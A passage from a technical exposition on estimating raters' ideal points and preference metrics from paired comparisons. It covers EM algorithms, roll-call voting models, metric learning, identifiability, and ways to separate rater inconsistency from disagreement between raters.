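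Tsai and Böckenholt devised a variant of this algorithm for studies in which each judge compares every possible pair. It fits a family of models that includes the wandering ideal point. They report that it is straightforward to program and converges quickly even when the data are sparse. They applied it to one paired comparison experiment and used the fitted model to interpret how the similarity of the options and the differences between judges affected preferences. A companion paper, *Individual differences in paired comparison data* (Böckenholt and Tsai, 2001), shows that the method makes maximum likelihood feasible for Thurstone's family of models even with many items. *Two-level linear paired comparison models* (2002) applies the method to a study of people's values in which the choices were graded by strength of preference.

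When the expectations are estimated from random draws, the likelihood can fall between iterations, which the proof rules out for exact expectations. If a rater's ideal has a standard deviation of 1 given the choices, the average of 100 independent draws is typically off by 0.1. This error makes the estimates fluctuate from one iteration to the next. The error is usually larger with Gibbs sampling, because successive draws resemble each other. Analysts therefore use more draws as the estimates settle, and judge convergence from the trend over many iterations.

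Cattelan examines pairwise likelihood, another way to avoid the large integrals. It uses only the joint probabilities of two choices at a time, which require at most a two-dimensional normal distribution. In her simulations with 100 judges and four options, it performed about as well as full maximum likelihood in a simple model. In a more flexible model, full maximum likelihood did best. The average pairwise estimate in that model was off by as much as 16 per cent, mostly because of a few very large values, and the median was off by at most 4 per cent.

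### EM for large voting records

Political scientists face a different difficulty, the size of the data. A roll-call vote is a choice between two policies, the bill and whatever happens if it fails, and a legislature produces thousands of votes. Imai, Lo and Olmsted (2016), in *Fast Estimation of Ideal Points with Massive Data*, treat each legislator's ideal as an unknown parameter instead of averaging over its possible values. What they treat as hidden is the legislator's propensity to vote yes on each bill:

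propensity = α + βx + error,

where x is the legislator's ideal, α and β belong to the bill, and the error is standard normal. This is the comparison-noise formula from earlier. With a normal link, β equals 2k(a − b) and α equals −2k(a − b)m. Here the positions of the two policies are unknown as well, so the algorithm has to estimate α and β.

Once the ideals are parameters, the hidden propensities are independent of each other, and the E-step needs only truncated normals on one dimension. Writing p for α + βx at the current estimates, the expected propensity is p + φ(p)/Φ(p) after a yes vote and p − φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p)) after a no vote. If the legislator didn't vote, it is simply p. The M-step consists of linear regressions. On one dimension, with a standard normal prior, a legislator's new ideal is

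x = Σβ(propensity − α)/(1 + Σβ²),

where the sums run over the bills. A similar regression then updates each bill's α and β. Because the error variance is fixed at 1, the M-step doesn't need the variances of the propensities, whereas the wandering model needs the variances of the hidden ideals to estimate σ.

Imai and colleagues compared their algorithms with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of samples from the posterior distribution.

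| Data | EM | MCMC |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives, 102nd Congress | 6 seconds | over 2.5 hours |
| 19,443 survey responses from Japanese politicians and voters | 68 seconds | 3 hours 54 minutes |
| US Supreme Court, 77 terms | 4 seconds | just over 5 days |
| 10,000 Twitter users following 176 politicians | 35 minutes | 6.5 days |

Fitting the House data took less than one second with a looser stopping rule, and fitting the Japanese survey took 164 iterations. For the Supreme Court and Twitter data, the E-step has no exact formula, so the researchers used variational EM, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that treats groups of unknowns as independent. Variational EM maximises a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood.

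The researchers call the timings illustrative, because the length of an MCMC run is partly a matter of choice. MCMC also measures uncertainty, while EM alone gives only point estimates. To obtain standard errors, they used the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new votes from the fitted model, refits the model to them and records how much the estimates vary. A hundred repetitions for the House took just under a minute. The standard errors were too small for legislators who had missed many votes.

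EM and MCMC gave nearly identical ideals, except for people with little data. In one wave of the Japanese survey, which asked only two policy questions, 306 respondents gave the same two answers. EM placed all of them at −0.89, while the MCMC estimates ranged from about −3 to 0. The identical EM estimates look more precise than they are, since two answers can't locate anyone accurately. Monte Carlo EM averages over a rater's possible ideals, which avoids treating a single estimate as known when the rater has judged only a few pairs.

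### Slow convergence

EM takes smaller steps when the choices carry less of the information in the hidden draws. In the worked example, the choices carry about half as much information about μ as the hidden draws would, but about a seventh as much about σ, so near the maximum each iteration removes only about 14 per cent of the remaining error in σ.

This can cause a stopping rule to end the algorithm too early. If the analyst stops when both estimates move by less than 0.01, the algorithm stops at the seventh iteration with σ = 2.07, about 0.06 above the maximum. Bringing σ within 0.005 of the maximum takes about 24 iterations. The error of 0.06 matters little with 200 choices, because the standard error of σ is about 0.27. With 20,000 choices in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.027, and stopping early would be the larger source of error.

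Imai and colleagues also acknowledge that a small change between iterations may mean slow progress instead of convergence. They stop only when the correlation between successive sets of estimates exceeds 0.999999. A more direct check is the slope of the log-likelihood at the final estimates, which should be close to zero. In the wandering model on one dimension, the slope for μ is the size of the last EM step in μ multiplied by n/σ², so the slope can be steep even after a small step if n is large.

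### A consistent rater and a shrinking σ

Suppose the rater picks the upper answer all 100 times at midpoint 5 and the lower answer all 100 times at midpoint 8. Any ideal between 5 and 8 is consistent with every choice, so the likelihood keeps rising as σ approaches zero. This is the separation that Li and Xu describe.

EM gives no error message when this problem occurs. From μ = 6.5 and σ = 2, the first five iterations reduce σ to 1.68, 1.41, 1.20, 1.03 and 0.91. The steps then shrink, to less than 1 per cent of σ per iteration at σ = 0.5 and less than 0.1 per cent at σ = 0.4. An analyst with an ordinary stopping rule would report a spread of about 0.4 and an ideal of 6.5, but these numbers come from the stopping rule and the starting value respectively, not from the data.

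The analyst can detect this before fitting by sorting the choices by midpoint. If every upper choice has a midpoint at or below that of every lower choice, σ will shrink towards zero. This can happen even when the rater sometimes hesitates. For example, if the choices at midpoint 5 are mixed but all those at midpoint 8 are lower, the likelihood is highest as σ approaches zero and μ approaches 5.

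In these cases the analyst can report an interval for the ideal, here 5 to 8, or add pairs with midpoints inside that interval. The analyst can also penalise extreme estimates. Cattelan describes the same failure in sport, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite score, and cites two methods that keep the score finite. Mease's method adds a penalty to the likelihood, and Firth's reduces the bias of the estimates. A prior on σ has a similar effect, but the estimate of σ then depends heavily on the prior.

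### Local maxima and equivalent answers

The wandering model on a known caution scale has one peak, so EM cannot converge to a lower one. The voting model is not guaranteed to have only one peak, because it multiplies two unknowns, x and β. If every ideal and every β in that model starts at exactly zero, and their priors are centred on zero, the regressions return zero and the algorithm never moves, however strong the pattern in the votes. Imai and colleagues start from random values and recommend trying several starting points.

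If different starting values lead to different final log-likelihoods, at least one run has stopped at a local maximum, and the analyst keeps the fit with the highest value. Agreement between the starts is reassuring but doesn't rule out a higher peak. The analyst should also check that the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction at the final estimates. In Cattelan's simulations, the routines maximising the full likelihood sometimes stopped at points where it did not. For a related unfolding model of voting, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) use a form of MCMC that runs several linked chains, some on a flattened version of the posterior, where they can move between peaks more easily. They report that it is more accurate and converges better than existing routines.

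Different starts can also reach the same log-likelihood with different estimates, which a single run would not reveal. Suppose all 200 pairs had midpoint 5 and the rater chose the upper answer in 69 per cent of them. As shown earlier, every μ and σ with μ = 5 + 0.496σ then fits equally well. EM converges to μ = 5.91 and σ = 1.84 if it starts from μ = 5 and σ = 2, but to μ = 6.82 and σ = 3.68 if it starts from μ = 5 and σ = 4.

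The analyst can detect the problem by restarting with several values of σ, or by checking the rank condition on the compared pairs before collecting any choices. In the voting model, the positions are unknown, so shifting, stretching or reversing the whole scale also leaves the fit unchanged.

Equivalent solutions can differ in substance as well as in scale. Cattelan fitted the students' university choices with a model in which preferences for different universities can be correlated. The correlation between liking Paris and liking St. Gallen is −0.50 in one solution and −0.69 in another with exactly the same fit. Tsai (2001), in *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, derives conditions for checking whether the parameters of such models are identifiable. When they are not, the analyst can report only quantities that are the same in every equivalent solution,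 such as the choice probabilities for the pairs already compared.

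## What can be learned when the options' positions or the distance measure are unknown?

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows where every answer lies and that a step of length counts as much as a step of caution. But a rater may care far more about one feature than the other. For example, the rater with an ideal of caution 6 and length 4 chose an answer with caution 4 and length 5 over one with caution 7 and length 7. If a step of length counted only a quarter as much in squared distance, the squared distance from the ideal would be 4.25 for the first answer and 3.25 for the second, so a rater with the same ideal would choose the second. An observer who assumes the wrong weights can therefore infer the wrong ideal.

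### Learning the weights along with the ideal

The weights form a symmetric matrix M, called the metric, and the squared distance of an answer x from the ideal w becomes (x − w)ᵀM(x − w). The diagonal entries of M give the weight of each feature, and the other entries describe how features interact. For example, with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, an answer 2 units too cautious and 2 units too long has a squared distance of 4, but an answer 2 units too cautious and 2 units too short has a squared distance of 12. This rater tolerates extra length in a cautious answer, perhaps because warnings take up space. If caution is fixed at 8, the rater's preferred length is 5 instead of 4.

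Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, propose what they believe is the first method for learning M and w together. It relies on an expansion of a's advantage over b in squared distance:

bᵀMb − aᵀMa + (a − b)·v, where v = 2Mw.

The formula is linear in M and v, although M and w multiply each other, and knowing M and v gives w = M⁻¹v/2.

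Suppose the observer could see the exact advantage in every pair. For a candidate M, subtracting the first two terms leaves (a − b)·v, and the same v must fit this remainder in every pair. With enough pairs, no v fits the remainders for most candidates, so the observer can narrow down M without knowing w. Real choices show only the sign of each advantage, so the computer searches for a metric and a set of distances that agree with the choices and nearly allow a single v to fit every pair. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Least squares then gives w, which the computer can use to re-estimate M. For a noisy rater, Xu and Davenport replace the penalty for wrong signs with the likelihood under a logistic link.

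They also prove that, for a fixed M, the ideal is identifiable if and only if M is positive definite, meaning that any displacement from the ideal produces a positive distance. Moving the ideal from w to w′ changes a's advantage over b by 2(a − b)ᵀM(w′ − w). If this change is zero for every pair, then M(w′ − w) is zero, which implies w′ = w when M is positive definite. If M is not positive definite, the ideal can move in some direction without changing any distance. For example, if length has no weight, raters with ideals (6, 4) and (6, 9) make the same choices.

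A small weight causes a milder version of the problem. If caution has weight 1 and length has weight 0.01, then v is (12, 0.08) for the ideal (6, 4), and an error of 0.04 in the second number of v moves the estimated length from 4 to 6. Xu and Davenport point out that such an error hardly affects the predicted preferences, and they measure the accuracy of w with the metric. This measure is reasonable for predicting the rater's choices, but it doesn't justify reporting 6 as the length the rater wants.

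Without noise, the choices determine M at most up to scale. Doubling M doubles every squared distance, so the nearer answer stays nearer, and w is unchanged because v doubles too. With noise and a known link, the choice probabilities depend on k and M only through their product kM. We can learn from them that length counts a quarter as much as caution, but we can't tell whether the weights are large or the rater is reliable.

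### Tests on simulated and real choices

In their simulations, Xu and Davenport generated 100 items, an ideal and a metric, and drew between 10 and 500 noiseless comparisons. They repeated this 100 times for each setting, with 2, 5 and 10 features. The errors in the ideal and the metric fell towards zero with more comparisons. With two features, the method found the ideal and the ten best items more accurately than two methods that gave all features equal weight, and it was only slightly less accurate than them when the true weights were equal. With five features, alternating between M and w reduced the error in the ideal by up to nearly 60 per cent with 40 to 200 comparisons, but helped little outside that range. The simulations excluded nearly singular metrics, for which the ideal is hardest to recover.

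The real data came from admissions to an engineering doctoral programme at Georgia Tech. Xu and Davenport took 33 applicants who had won fellowships, 33 who had been admitted without one and 34 who had been rejected. They treated each applicant as preferred to everyone in a lower group, which gave 3,333 comparisons. The fitted metric gave most weight to combinations of writing score and grade average, then to recommendation letters, and least to the quantitative and verbal test scores. They had expected this order.

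The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Grades run up to 4, writing scores to 6 and letter scores to about 20, while the two test scores span 40 points. If the scores entered the fit on those scales, the larger weights on the narrower scales could reflect only the units. The fitted ideals are also hard to interpret literally. The ideal grade average was 4.06, just above the maximum, and it was 35 in a fit with only grades and quantitative scores. Xu and Davenport interpret such values as a preference for the highest possible score. An ideal beyond the end of the caution scale behaves the same way.

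In a second dataset, 88 applicants had scores from 1 to 10. Fewer than 20 per cent of the available comparisons were enough to identify over 90 per cent of the top 22 applicants and over 80 per cent of the top 11. This shows that the method can recover a ranking, but it doesn't show that the weights describe what the committee cared about. Xu and Davenport suggest that a fitted metric might reveal whether an evaluator gives weight to race or gender, but they warn that they have no confidence intervals for the weights and that a feature may receive weight because it is correlated with something unrecorded.

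### Raters who share a metric

A single rater has to judge at least d(d + 1)/2 + d different pairs to determine both M and w, because together they contain that many unknowns. That is 65 pairs for ten features and 5,150 for a hundred. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of pairs each rater must judge by assuming that all raters have the same metric but different ideals. With K raters, the average rater then needs to judge at least d + d(d + 1)/(2K) pairs.

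| Raters | Pairs per rater, 10 features | Pairs per rater, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 5,150 |
| 5 | 21 | 1,110 |
| 55 | 11 | 192 |

Canal and colleagues construct sets of pairs that reach this minimum. Each rater must still judge at least d pairs to reveal their ideal. A rater who judges exactly d pairs doesn't help determine the metric, but the observer can locate that rater's ideal once the other raters' judgments have determined the metric. These counts assume that the observer knows the exact difference in squared distance for each pair. If the link function is known, exact choice probabilities provide the same information, so the counts refer to distinct pairs, not individual choices.

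Adding raters doesn't reduce the number of answers needed, which is at least d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 for d features. With two features, the minimum is six. Even when the weights are known, answers on a common line or circle cannot determine the ideal. When the weights are unknown, answers on any conic, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, also cannot determine it. Five answers are therefore too few, because some conic passes through any five points.

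For single noisy choices with a known link, Canal and colleagues prove that the estimates of the metric and of each rater's v approach the true values as choices accumulate. Halving their bound on the error takes about sixteen times as many choices. If the metric depends on only r combinations of features and there are enough raters, the number of choices needed per rater for good predictions grows roughly with r instead of d.

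The noisy version also assumes that all raters are equally reliable. The choices determine kM, so two raters with the same weights but different noise constants have different values of kM. An analyst who expects reliability to differ would have to give each rater a separate k.

### Too few choices per rater

If each rater judges d pairs or fewer, even an unlimited number of raters generally reveals nothing about the metric. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves this for answers in general position, and the expansion of a's advantage shows why. Under any other positive definite metric M′, the first two terms of the expansion can be calculated for each pair. The rest of the advantage must equal (a − b)·v′, which gives one linear equation per pair in the d coordinates of v′. These equations always have a solution when there are at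 most d pairs and their differences a − b are linearly independent, so every rater has some ideal that fits their judgments exactly under M′.

Suppose the rater with ideal (6, 4) weights caution and length equally and judges two pairs, (7, 4) against (4, 4) and (4, 5) against (4, 1). The first answer has an advantage of 3 in the first pair and 8 in the second. A rater with ideal (6, 7) who gives length a quarter of the weight of caution produces the same two advantages. If length has weight q relative to caution, an ideal length of 3 + 1/q fits both pairs. A second rater who judges two pairs adds two equations, but also adds the two unknown coordinates of their own ideal.

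The result doesn't apply when the answers that each rater sees lie on a line or in another low-dimensional subspace. Suppose one group of raters compares answers that differ only in caution. Two pairs with different midpoints are enough to determine the weight on caution, because only one coordinate of each rater's ideal is relevant. A second group compares answers that differ only in length, and a third compares answers in which caution and length rise together by equal steps. The third group's choices determine the sum of all four entries of M. Subtracting the two feature weights from this sum and halving the remainder gives the interaction.

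The observer may learn the whole metric this way without learning any one rater's ideal. A rater who compares answers along a line chooses as if they had an ideal on that line, which Wang and colleagues call a phantom ideal point. For example, with the earlier interaction of −0.5, the rater whose ideal is caution 6 and length 4 prefers caution 7 among answers of length 6.

With single lines, the observer needs at least d(d + 1)/2 different directions. Wang and colleagues simulated noisy raters with ten features, for which the minimum is 55 directions, and used 80. With enough raters on each line, two choices per rater gave a good estimate of the metric. The method still worked when the simulated items lay slightly off the lines, but not when they lay far off. An analyst who can write new answers could give them this structure, but existing answers would have to fall into such groups already.

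### Do people share a metric?

Researchers usually assume a shared metric because people tend to agree about which items are similar. Canal and colleagues tested the assumption on the preferences of 48 people who compared every pair of 37 colours. They described each colour by three features from a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. If preferences followed perceived similarity, weighting the features equally should have predicted the choices well, but a learned metric predicted them markedly better and gave most of the weight to lightness. People can therefore agree about how similar two colours are but weight the features differently when choosing a favourite than when judging similarity.

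With fewer than about 20 pairs per person, a shared metric predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person, but with many pairs, separate metrics did better. This suggests that people's weights differ, because pooling the data should not make predictions worse if everyone had the same metric. The extra parameters could also have absorbed some other departure from the model. With only three features, each person's metric and ideal have nine unknowns, and the 48 people could judge enough pairs to estimate them. With a hundred features, few raters could judge the 5,150 pairs needed to check whether their metric matches anyone else's.

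### Maps that give the same choices

So far the answers have had known positions. In unfolding they are unknown too, and many different maps give the same choice probabilities.

The choice probabilities stay the same if every answer and every ideal is moved by the same amount, the whole map is rotated or reflected, and all distances are multiplied by c, as long as the noise constant k is divided by c² to offset the change in squared distances. For example, replacing each position x on the caution scale with 20 − 2x doubles every distance and reverses the scale, so a high position now means less caution. The ideal at 6 moves to 8, and the answers at 7 and 4 move to 6 and 12. The difference in squared distance rises from 3 to 12, and reducing k from 0.133 to 0.033 keeps the probability of choosing the first answer at 0.60. With a wandering ideal, the probabilities stay the same if the spread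 σ is multiplied by c.

If the metric is unknown as well, the observer can also stretch one feature more than another or slant the map, and change M to compensate. For example, giving length a quarter of the weight is equivalent to halving all lengths and keeping the weights equal. Fitted weights are therefore meaningful only when something other than the choices has fixed the positions.

### Pairs that appear once

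In roll-call voting, each pair of options usually appears only once. Suppose the legislators' ideals are known and each bill gets many votes. With one feature, the argument of the link function is 2k(a − b)(w − m). The votes reveal the midpoint m, where this changes sign, and the slope 2k(a − b). Options at 7 and 4 with k = 0.133 give the same vote probabilities as options at 6 and 5 with k = 0.4. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standard voting model, in which k can differ between bills. In that case, the votes reveal the midpoint but not the two positions.

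With two or more features, even a known k doesn't determine the options' positions. The slope then gives a − b and the votes give the dividing line (or hyperplane), but moving both options by the same amount parallel to that line changes neither. For example, the pair (7, 7) and (4, 5) has the dividing line 3 × caution + 2 × length = 28.5. Adding 2 to each caution score and subtracting 3 from each length score gives (9, 4) and (6, 2), which have the same dividing line and the same difference. Every rater, whatever their ideal, would choose the same way between the new pair as between the old one.

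An option must have the same position in every pair it appears in, which adds constraints. Suppose choices among three answers a, b and c on one dimension give midpoints of 3.5 for a and b, 5.5 for a and c, and 7 for b and c. Then a = 3.5 + 5.5 − 7 = 2, so b = 5 and c = 9. This works even if k is unknown and differs from pair to pair. Four answers have six midpoints but only four positions, so the midpoints can also be inconsistent with the model. For instance, the midpoint of a and b plus that of c and d has to equal the midpoint of a and c plus that of b and d.

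Surveys provide some of this repetition. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) places the possible responses to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", on the same scale as the respondents' ideals. It compares every response with the same reference response, and each comparison has a slope and a midpoint. If these all come from fixed positions, the midpoint minus a quarter of the slope always equals the reference response's position. The paper works with the slopes and midpoints instead of the positions, which makes the response curves more flexible.

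### Covariances that no choice reveals

An analyst who has no map can give each answer a separate value for each rater and estimate how these values vary and correlate across raters. Many different covariance matrices lead to exactly the same choices, so a positive correlation between two answers may not mean that they appeal to the same taste. Tsai worked out in 2003 which matrices are equivalent.

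This happens because choices depend only on differences between values. If some raters like every answer more than other raters do, all the variances and covariances rise, but no choice changes. More generally, for any numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, adding dᵢ + dⱼ to every entry (i, j) of the covariance matrix leaves the variances and covariances of all differences unchanged. This gives another possible model as long as the new matrix is still a valid covariance matrix. The two models below differ in this way, and both give answers A, B and C average values of 1, 0 and 0.

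| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of B and of C | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of A with B and with C | 0 | 1 |
| Covariance of B with C | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of any difference | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of choosing A over B | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In the first model, raters disagree equally about all three answers, and whether they like one is unrelated to whether they like another. In the second, they disagree most about A, and those who like A also tend to like B and C. Every combination of choices by one rater also has the same probability under both models, so studying several choices together doesn't help tell the models apart. Multiplying the average values by a positive number c and the covariances by c² doesn't change the choice probabilities either. This is how the two correlations between Paris and St. Gallen could fit Cattelan's data equally well. An analyst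 can compare the variances of differences with one another, but can't interpret a single correlation.

### Fixing the scale

The simplest remedy is to normalise. Seo and colleagues describe the common convention of giving the legislators' ideals a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which fixes the origin and the unit. This assumes nothing false about a single group, but it makes the numbers relative to that group. If one group of raters has an average ideal of 6 and another has an average of 8, normalising each group separately sets both averages to 0 and hides the difference.

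Normalisation doesn't determine which end of the scale is which. To settle this, Seo and colleagues suggest requiring the most extreme conservative legislators to have positive ideal points. The analyst only needs to know which side those legislators are on.

Anchors use more outside knowledge. Fixing two answers at known positions on one dimension sets the origin, unit and direction, and makes different groups comparable if they judge the same anchors. This assumes that the anchors' positions are correct and that every group perceives them the same way. Suppose the analyst fixes one answer at 2 and another at 9, but the second is actually at 8. All distances from 2 are then stretched by a factor of 7/6, so a rater with an ideal of 6 appears to have one of about 6.7.

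Priors have a similar effect to normalisation but are less strict. A normal prior on the ideals favours maps with a particular centre and spread, although shifted and stretched versions fit the votes equally well. Priors that are symmetric around zero can't determine the direction of the scale. Lei and Rodriguez also use priors to keep the responses to a question in the right order. Because a question can be worded positively or negatively, they let its response scale run either way and estimate the direction from the data.

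The prior can also affect which votes count as evidence about a legislator's ideal point. In November 2021, six progressive members of the US House of Representatives known as "the Squad" joined conservative Republicans in voting against an infrastructure bill. A single dividing point can't put both ends of a scale on the same side, so standard models move such legislators towards the centre. Seo and colleagues add a possible shift to each vote and use a prior under which most shifts are zero. Imai and colleagues' algorithm ranked 47.5 per cent of the House elected in 2018 as more liberal than Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Squad. With the shifts, the figure was 3.2 per cent, which fits her policy positions much better.

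Unfolding models of the kind that Lei and Rodriguez use treat such a vote as sincere, because they allow people at opposite ends to reject the same proposal for being too far from what either wants. Seo and colleagues instead treat it as a protest, and it may be impossible to tell from the votes alone which account is right. Seo and colleagues prove that their shifts leave the ideals identifiable up to a reversal of the scale, provided that fewer than half of the legislators and fewer than half of the bills have any shifted votes. A group of raters who all overvalue warnings would violate this condition, because their bias would shift their choices on every pair that differs in caution.

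## Can choices tell one inconsistent rater from many raters with different ideals?

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 choices between answers at 6 and 4 on the caution scale, and 69 per cent favour the answer at 6. A single rater whose ideal is drawn afresh for each choice from a normal distribution (μ = 6, σ = 2) would produce this share, because each ideal lies above the midpoint, 5, with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69. A population of 1,000 raters with fixed ideals from the same distribution would also produce it. The difference matters because the developer could write a different answer for each fixed rater, but can do little for the inconsistent rater except aim near 6.

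Adding other pairs doesn't help. At midpoint 8, for example, the share is 16 per cent in both cases. If the labels are anonymous and each fixed rater gives only one label, any given set of labels has the same probability in both cases, so no analysis can tell the two cases apart.

### Asking the same rater twice

A second choice from the same rater on the same pair separates the two cases. A rater with a fixed ideal always repeats the first choice, while a rater with a wandering ideal repeats it only when both draws fall on the same side of the midpoint, which has probability 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. Two different raters agree 57 per cent of the time in either case, so the developer has to know which labels came from the same person.

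If one of these two extremes is true, a few repeats are enough to tell which. A single reversal rules out fixed ideals, unless it was a slip. If every ideal wandered, the probability of six repeats without a reversal would be less than 4 per cent.

Most populations probably lie somewhere in between. Let B be the variance of the standing differences between raters and V the variance of each rater's own wandering. The two ideals behind one rater's two choices then have correlation ρ = B/(B + V). If the midpoint is at the population mean, a standard result for correlated normal variables gives

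repeat rate = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A repeat rate of two thirds therefore means ρ is 0.5. With a total variance of 4, the standing differences and the wandering each have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4. At ρ = 0.8, raters still reverse about one choice in five, so they can reverse their choices often even when the standing differences are large.

Under the wandering model, the second question can use new answers with the same midpoint, so it is harder for raters to repeat a choice from memory. Repeated questions separate lasting differences between raters from variation within a rater, but telling a wandering ideal from comparison noise still requires pairs with different gaps between their answers.

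### Three explanations for a split vote

A third possibility is that some raters have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which kinds of label can separate all three explanations, without assuming an ideal point or any other model of utility.

For one pair of answers, give each rater a tendency between −1 and 1, equal to the probability of preferring the first answer minus the probability of preferring the second. The analysis uses three quantities:

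- the average direction A, which is the mean tendency across raters
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of the tendency across raters
- the non-binary share α, which is the proportion of responses that would be a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the form allowed it.

When the form forces a choice, the model replaces each non-binary response with a fair coin toss. The probability of a label for the first answer is then (1 + A)/2, which doesn't involve τ or α. Anonymous single labels therefore identify only A, but they do limit τ and α, because a rater who is undecided part of the time can't have a strong tendency. The possible values are exactly those with α ≤ 1 − |A| and τ ≤ 1 − α − A². The 69 per cent share gives A = 0.38, which is consistent with all of the following.

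| Explanation | τ | α | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has the same wandering ideal | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| Every rater has a fixed ideal | 0.85 | 0 | 100% |
| 38% always prefer the upper answer and 62% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.62 | 69% |

Repeated labels identify τ. If we code the two answers as +1 and −1, τ is the average product of one rater's two labels minus A². Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater's two labels differ. For the fixed raters, these rates are 43 per cent and zero, which gives τ = 0.85. An option to abstain identifies α but not τ, so a study needs both repeated labels and an option to abstain to identify all three quantities.

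Saravanan and colleagues suggest that a developer might average out the disagreement if τ and α are both small, personalise if τ is large, and ask further questions if α is large. If each quantity is at least 0.1 from the threshold for "large", their guarantee of making the right decision for one pair with 95 per cent confidence requires about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 960 labels with an option to abstain. Far fewer were enough in simulations. With 512 single labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, all three kinds together reliably recovered the right decision, while single labels alone did little better than guessing. The simulated data came from the constructions in the proofs, so the experiment checks the theory but doesn't show how often real raters fall into each group.

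The method also assumes that a rater's two responses are independent given their lasting tendency, which would not hold if raters remembered their first choice. Suppose raters with identical wandering ideals remember and repeat their first choice 30 per cent of the time. Their repeat rate rises from 57 to 70 per cent, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.26. This is well above the threshold of 0.15 in the simulations, so the developer would personalise answers for raters who don't differ. The delay between the questions also matters, because an ideal that drifts over several weeks will look fixed if the second question comes an hour after the first.

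A large τ shows that raters differ persistently, but not why. They might have different values, or they might have read the instructions differently.

### Conflict within one rater

The non-binary share combines people who don't care with people who care about both sides. Suppose a rater's ideal is caution 6 and length 4, and both features count equally. In one pair, the first answer has caution 6 and length 5, and the second has caution 5 and length 4. Both are 1 point from the ideal, and the choice between them hardly matters. In another pair, the first answer has caution 6 and length 9, and the second has caution 1 and length 4. Both are 5 points from the ideal, but the first is far too long and the second is dangerously incautious. Under comparison noise, the rater splits evenly on both pairs.

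*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models this difference by giving a person several weighted priorities and adding up the support for each option separately. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent. If the combined total is high but the two sides nearly balance, the person is in conflict. In the first pair above, each option's support is 1 unit of squared distance, and in the second it is 25. A standard choice model uses only the difference between the two totals, which is zero for both pairs.

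Flanigan and Si looked for such indecision in 20 interview transcripts from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three choices between patients. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs on two or more choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any spoken reasoning, so the count of 18 probably overstates how many people were unable to decide.

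If people settle such conflicts by a habit that the learner doesn't expect, forced choices can mislead it. In simulations with five features, Flanigan and Si found that this reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and modestly on others. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. A report of indecision shows that the person's weighted priorities nearly balance on that pair, whereas a forced choice shows only which option the person chose.

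Some priorities don't appear in pairwise choices. For example, a rater may want answers for men and women to contain equally strong warnings, which no comparison between two answers to one question can express. Flanigan and Si prove that the weights on an extreme class of such priorities can't be identified from these comparisons. They describe someone who cares almost entirely about equal shares and very slightly about favouring family. In each separate choice, equality gives no reason to prefer either recipient, so the choices reflect only the preference for family, and the learner recommends a rule that always favours family. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, because the person may answer every one consistently.

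### The distribution of ideals from single choices

A developer who can't return to the same person may still want to know how ideals vary across a population. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024) study this problem for the nearest-option rule in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*. An earlier version, *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, covers the case where each person answers only one question. One answer isn't enough to locate a person's ideal, so the aim is to find the proportion of ideals in each cell between the boundaries.

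On one dimension, telling these cases apart is easy if the ideals are fixed and the choices contain no errors. The share of raters choosing the upper of two answers is the share whose ideals lie above the midpoint between them. Subtracting the shares for neighbouring midpoints gives the proportion of ideals between those midpoints. For example, the answers might lie at 2, 5 and 9, and the population's ideals might have mean 6 and standard deviation 2.

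| Midpoint | Share choosing the upper answer | Cell below this midpoint | Proportion of ideals in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 89.4% | below 3.5 | 10.6% |
| 5.5 | 59.9% | 3.5 to 5.5 | 29.6% |
| 7 | 30.9% | 5.5 to 7 | 29.0% |

The remaining 30.9 per cent lie above 7. These proportions also show how common each ranking of the answers is, but not how ideals are spread inside a cell.

With two features, boundaries can cross, and one choice per rater may no longer determine the proportion of raters with each ideal. Suppose half the raters want caution above 5 and half want length above 5. The raters who want more caution may be exactly those who want more length, or exactly those who want less. Both populations split evenly on each feature, so asking more raters one question each won't distinguish them. Asking each rater about both features would, because the developer could then count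 how many raters want each combination.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) relates this problem to voting. It cites a proof by Tatli and colleagues that, when there are enough features for every ranking to occur, combined pairwise results can't recover the proportion of people with each ranking. The results do set an upper limit on the proportion who like each option best. Anyone whose favourite is the answer at 5 will choose it over every alternative, so the proportion of such people can't exceed its lowest win rate. It wins 69 per cent of comparisons with the answer at 9, so at most 69 per cent of people can like it best. The true proportion in the example is 59 per cent. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) addresses the easier problem of identifying moments of the population's distribution, such as averages and variances, and uses them to choose single winners and committees.

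### Choosing the best of three

Another way to learn about combinations of preferences is to show three options at once. A rater who picks b from a, b and c has compared b with both alternatives while holding the same preferences. Among people with strict rankings,

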